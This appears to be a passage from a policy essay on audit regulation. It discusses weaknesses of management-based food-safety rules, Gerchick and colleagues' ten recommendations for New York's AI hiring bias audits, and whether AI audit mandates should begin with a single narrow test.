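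Many of the plans were also poor. When officials reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, they found significant violations at 44, nearly always because the plant had not fully analysed its hazards. Government inspectors were in these plants all the time, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Inspectors visited fish processors once a year and looked at one product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so they could check only the paperwork.

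Critics object that management-based rules reward firms for good documents. A firm has little to gain from writing down a hazard that inspectors would never find and would be expensive to fix. Its inside knowledge makes it the best judge of its risks but also helps it hide them. *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (Gunningham and Sinclair) describes mines where management systems imposed from outside failed to change what people did on site. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash) concludes that the benefits are real but unlikely to be large or reliable enough for environmental policy to depend on them. Coglianese and Crum want audits because they accept that firms may just "go through the motions".

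The auditor could test a few of the firm's claimed safeguards, chosen at random, since only reading the plan would not show whether they work. If a firm lists 40 safeguards and 10 of them don't work, testing three gives a 59% chance of finding at least one failure. This would miss hazards the firm left out, so the auditor should add a few from other sources, such as incidents at similar companies.

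### Ten changes to New York's audit

Gerchick and colleagues made ten recommendations for future audit laws after studying New York's hiring audits. Most respond to a specific difficulty:

| Recommendation | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Collect audits in a public register and post them at a standard web address | Finding them took hundreds of hours |
| Keep old audits available | Some new audits replaced the old ones at the same address |
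| Use a standard format that computers can read | The researchers could not find the date of the tool's first use in 86% of audits |
| Cover more groups | The required figures omit age, disability and pregnancy |
| Give auditors more access to the tool and its data | Auditors struggled to get the data they needed |
| Analyse applicants of unknown sex or race, and publish ranges | Most audits lacked these details for some applicants |
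| Explain pooled data and measure gaps at every possible cut-off | Employers don't necessarily use the median |
| Publish guidelines for reaching an overall verdict | Some auditors and vendors drew misleading conclusions of their own |
| Describe who reviews the results and acts on them | A reader cannot tell whether a bad result changes anything |
| Enforce the law, and require a registered audit before an employer uses a tool | The researchers knew of no enforcement action, and found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023 |

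Covering more groups and describing who acts on the results would extend what the audit examines. The other changes would mostly make the existing test more accurate, easier to find or harder to avoid. Even with all these changes, New York's audit would not check whether the tool picks good workers or protects their data. This gap is understandable because the study is about bias audits.

The recommended single official verdict would be easier for job seekers to understand than 23 ratios, but also easier to mistake for approval of the whole tool, as buyers may have done with the peanut plant's "superior" rating. Printing the list of unexamined properties beside the verdict might reduce that risk.

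Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that many of the changes would be hard to make and that all ten together would probably not be enough. They also mention rewards for people who uncover bias, like those software companies pay for reports of security flaws. Such rewards could let outsiders look for faults the auditor was not told to check.

### Should a law start with one test?

There are good practical reasons to start narrow. Qualified AI auditors are scarce, and Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more than they can deliver encourages them to cut corners. There are also no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria yet for auditing frontier AI. If a law requires auditors to assess everything before anyone knows how, their reports will probably be vague. The loosely worded American standard for DNA software illustrates the risk of setting requirements this way.

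A mandate's first metric may stay in place too long. The four-fifths rule dates from 1978 and still shapes how people read New York's audits. The city's agency defined the impact ratio in its own rules, so it could improve the measure without a new law, but in August 2026 it was still using the same rules despite three years of criticism. American regulators broadened their tests of air bags and child-resistant packaging only after people had been hurt. Such delays are more harmful with AI, because models can change within months while official standards often take years.

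Brundage and colleagues would write lasting goals into the standards and let auditors' methods change. That helps only if somebody has to revisit the methods, because an agency that merely has the power to do so may leave them unchanged, as happened in New York. A legislature could force a review by making the metric expire after, say, three years unless the regulator publishes evidence that it still works.

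A mandate could also save auditors' time by covering fewer companies instead of fewer properties. Brundage and colleagues suggest starting with government purchases, by requiring audits before public bodies buy AI for areas such as health and defence. Auditors would then learn to examine several properties on a small number of systems before a law applied the same audit to everyone.
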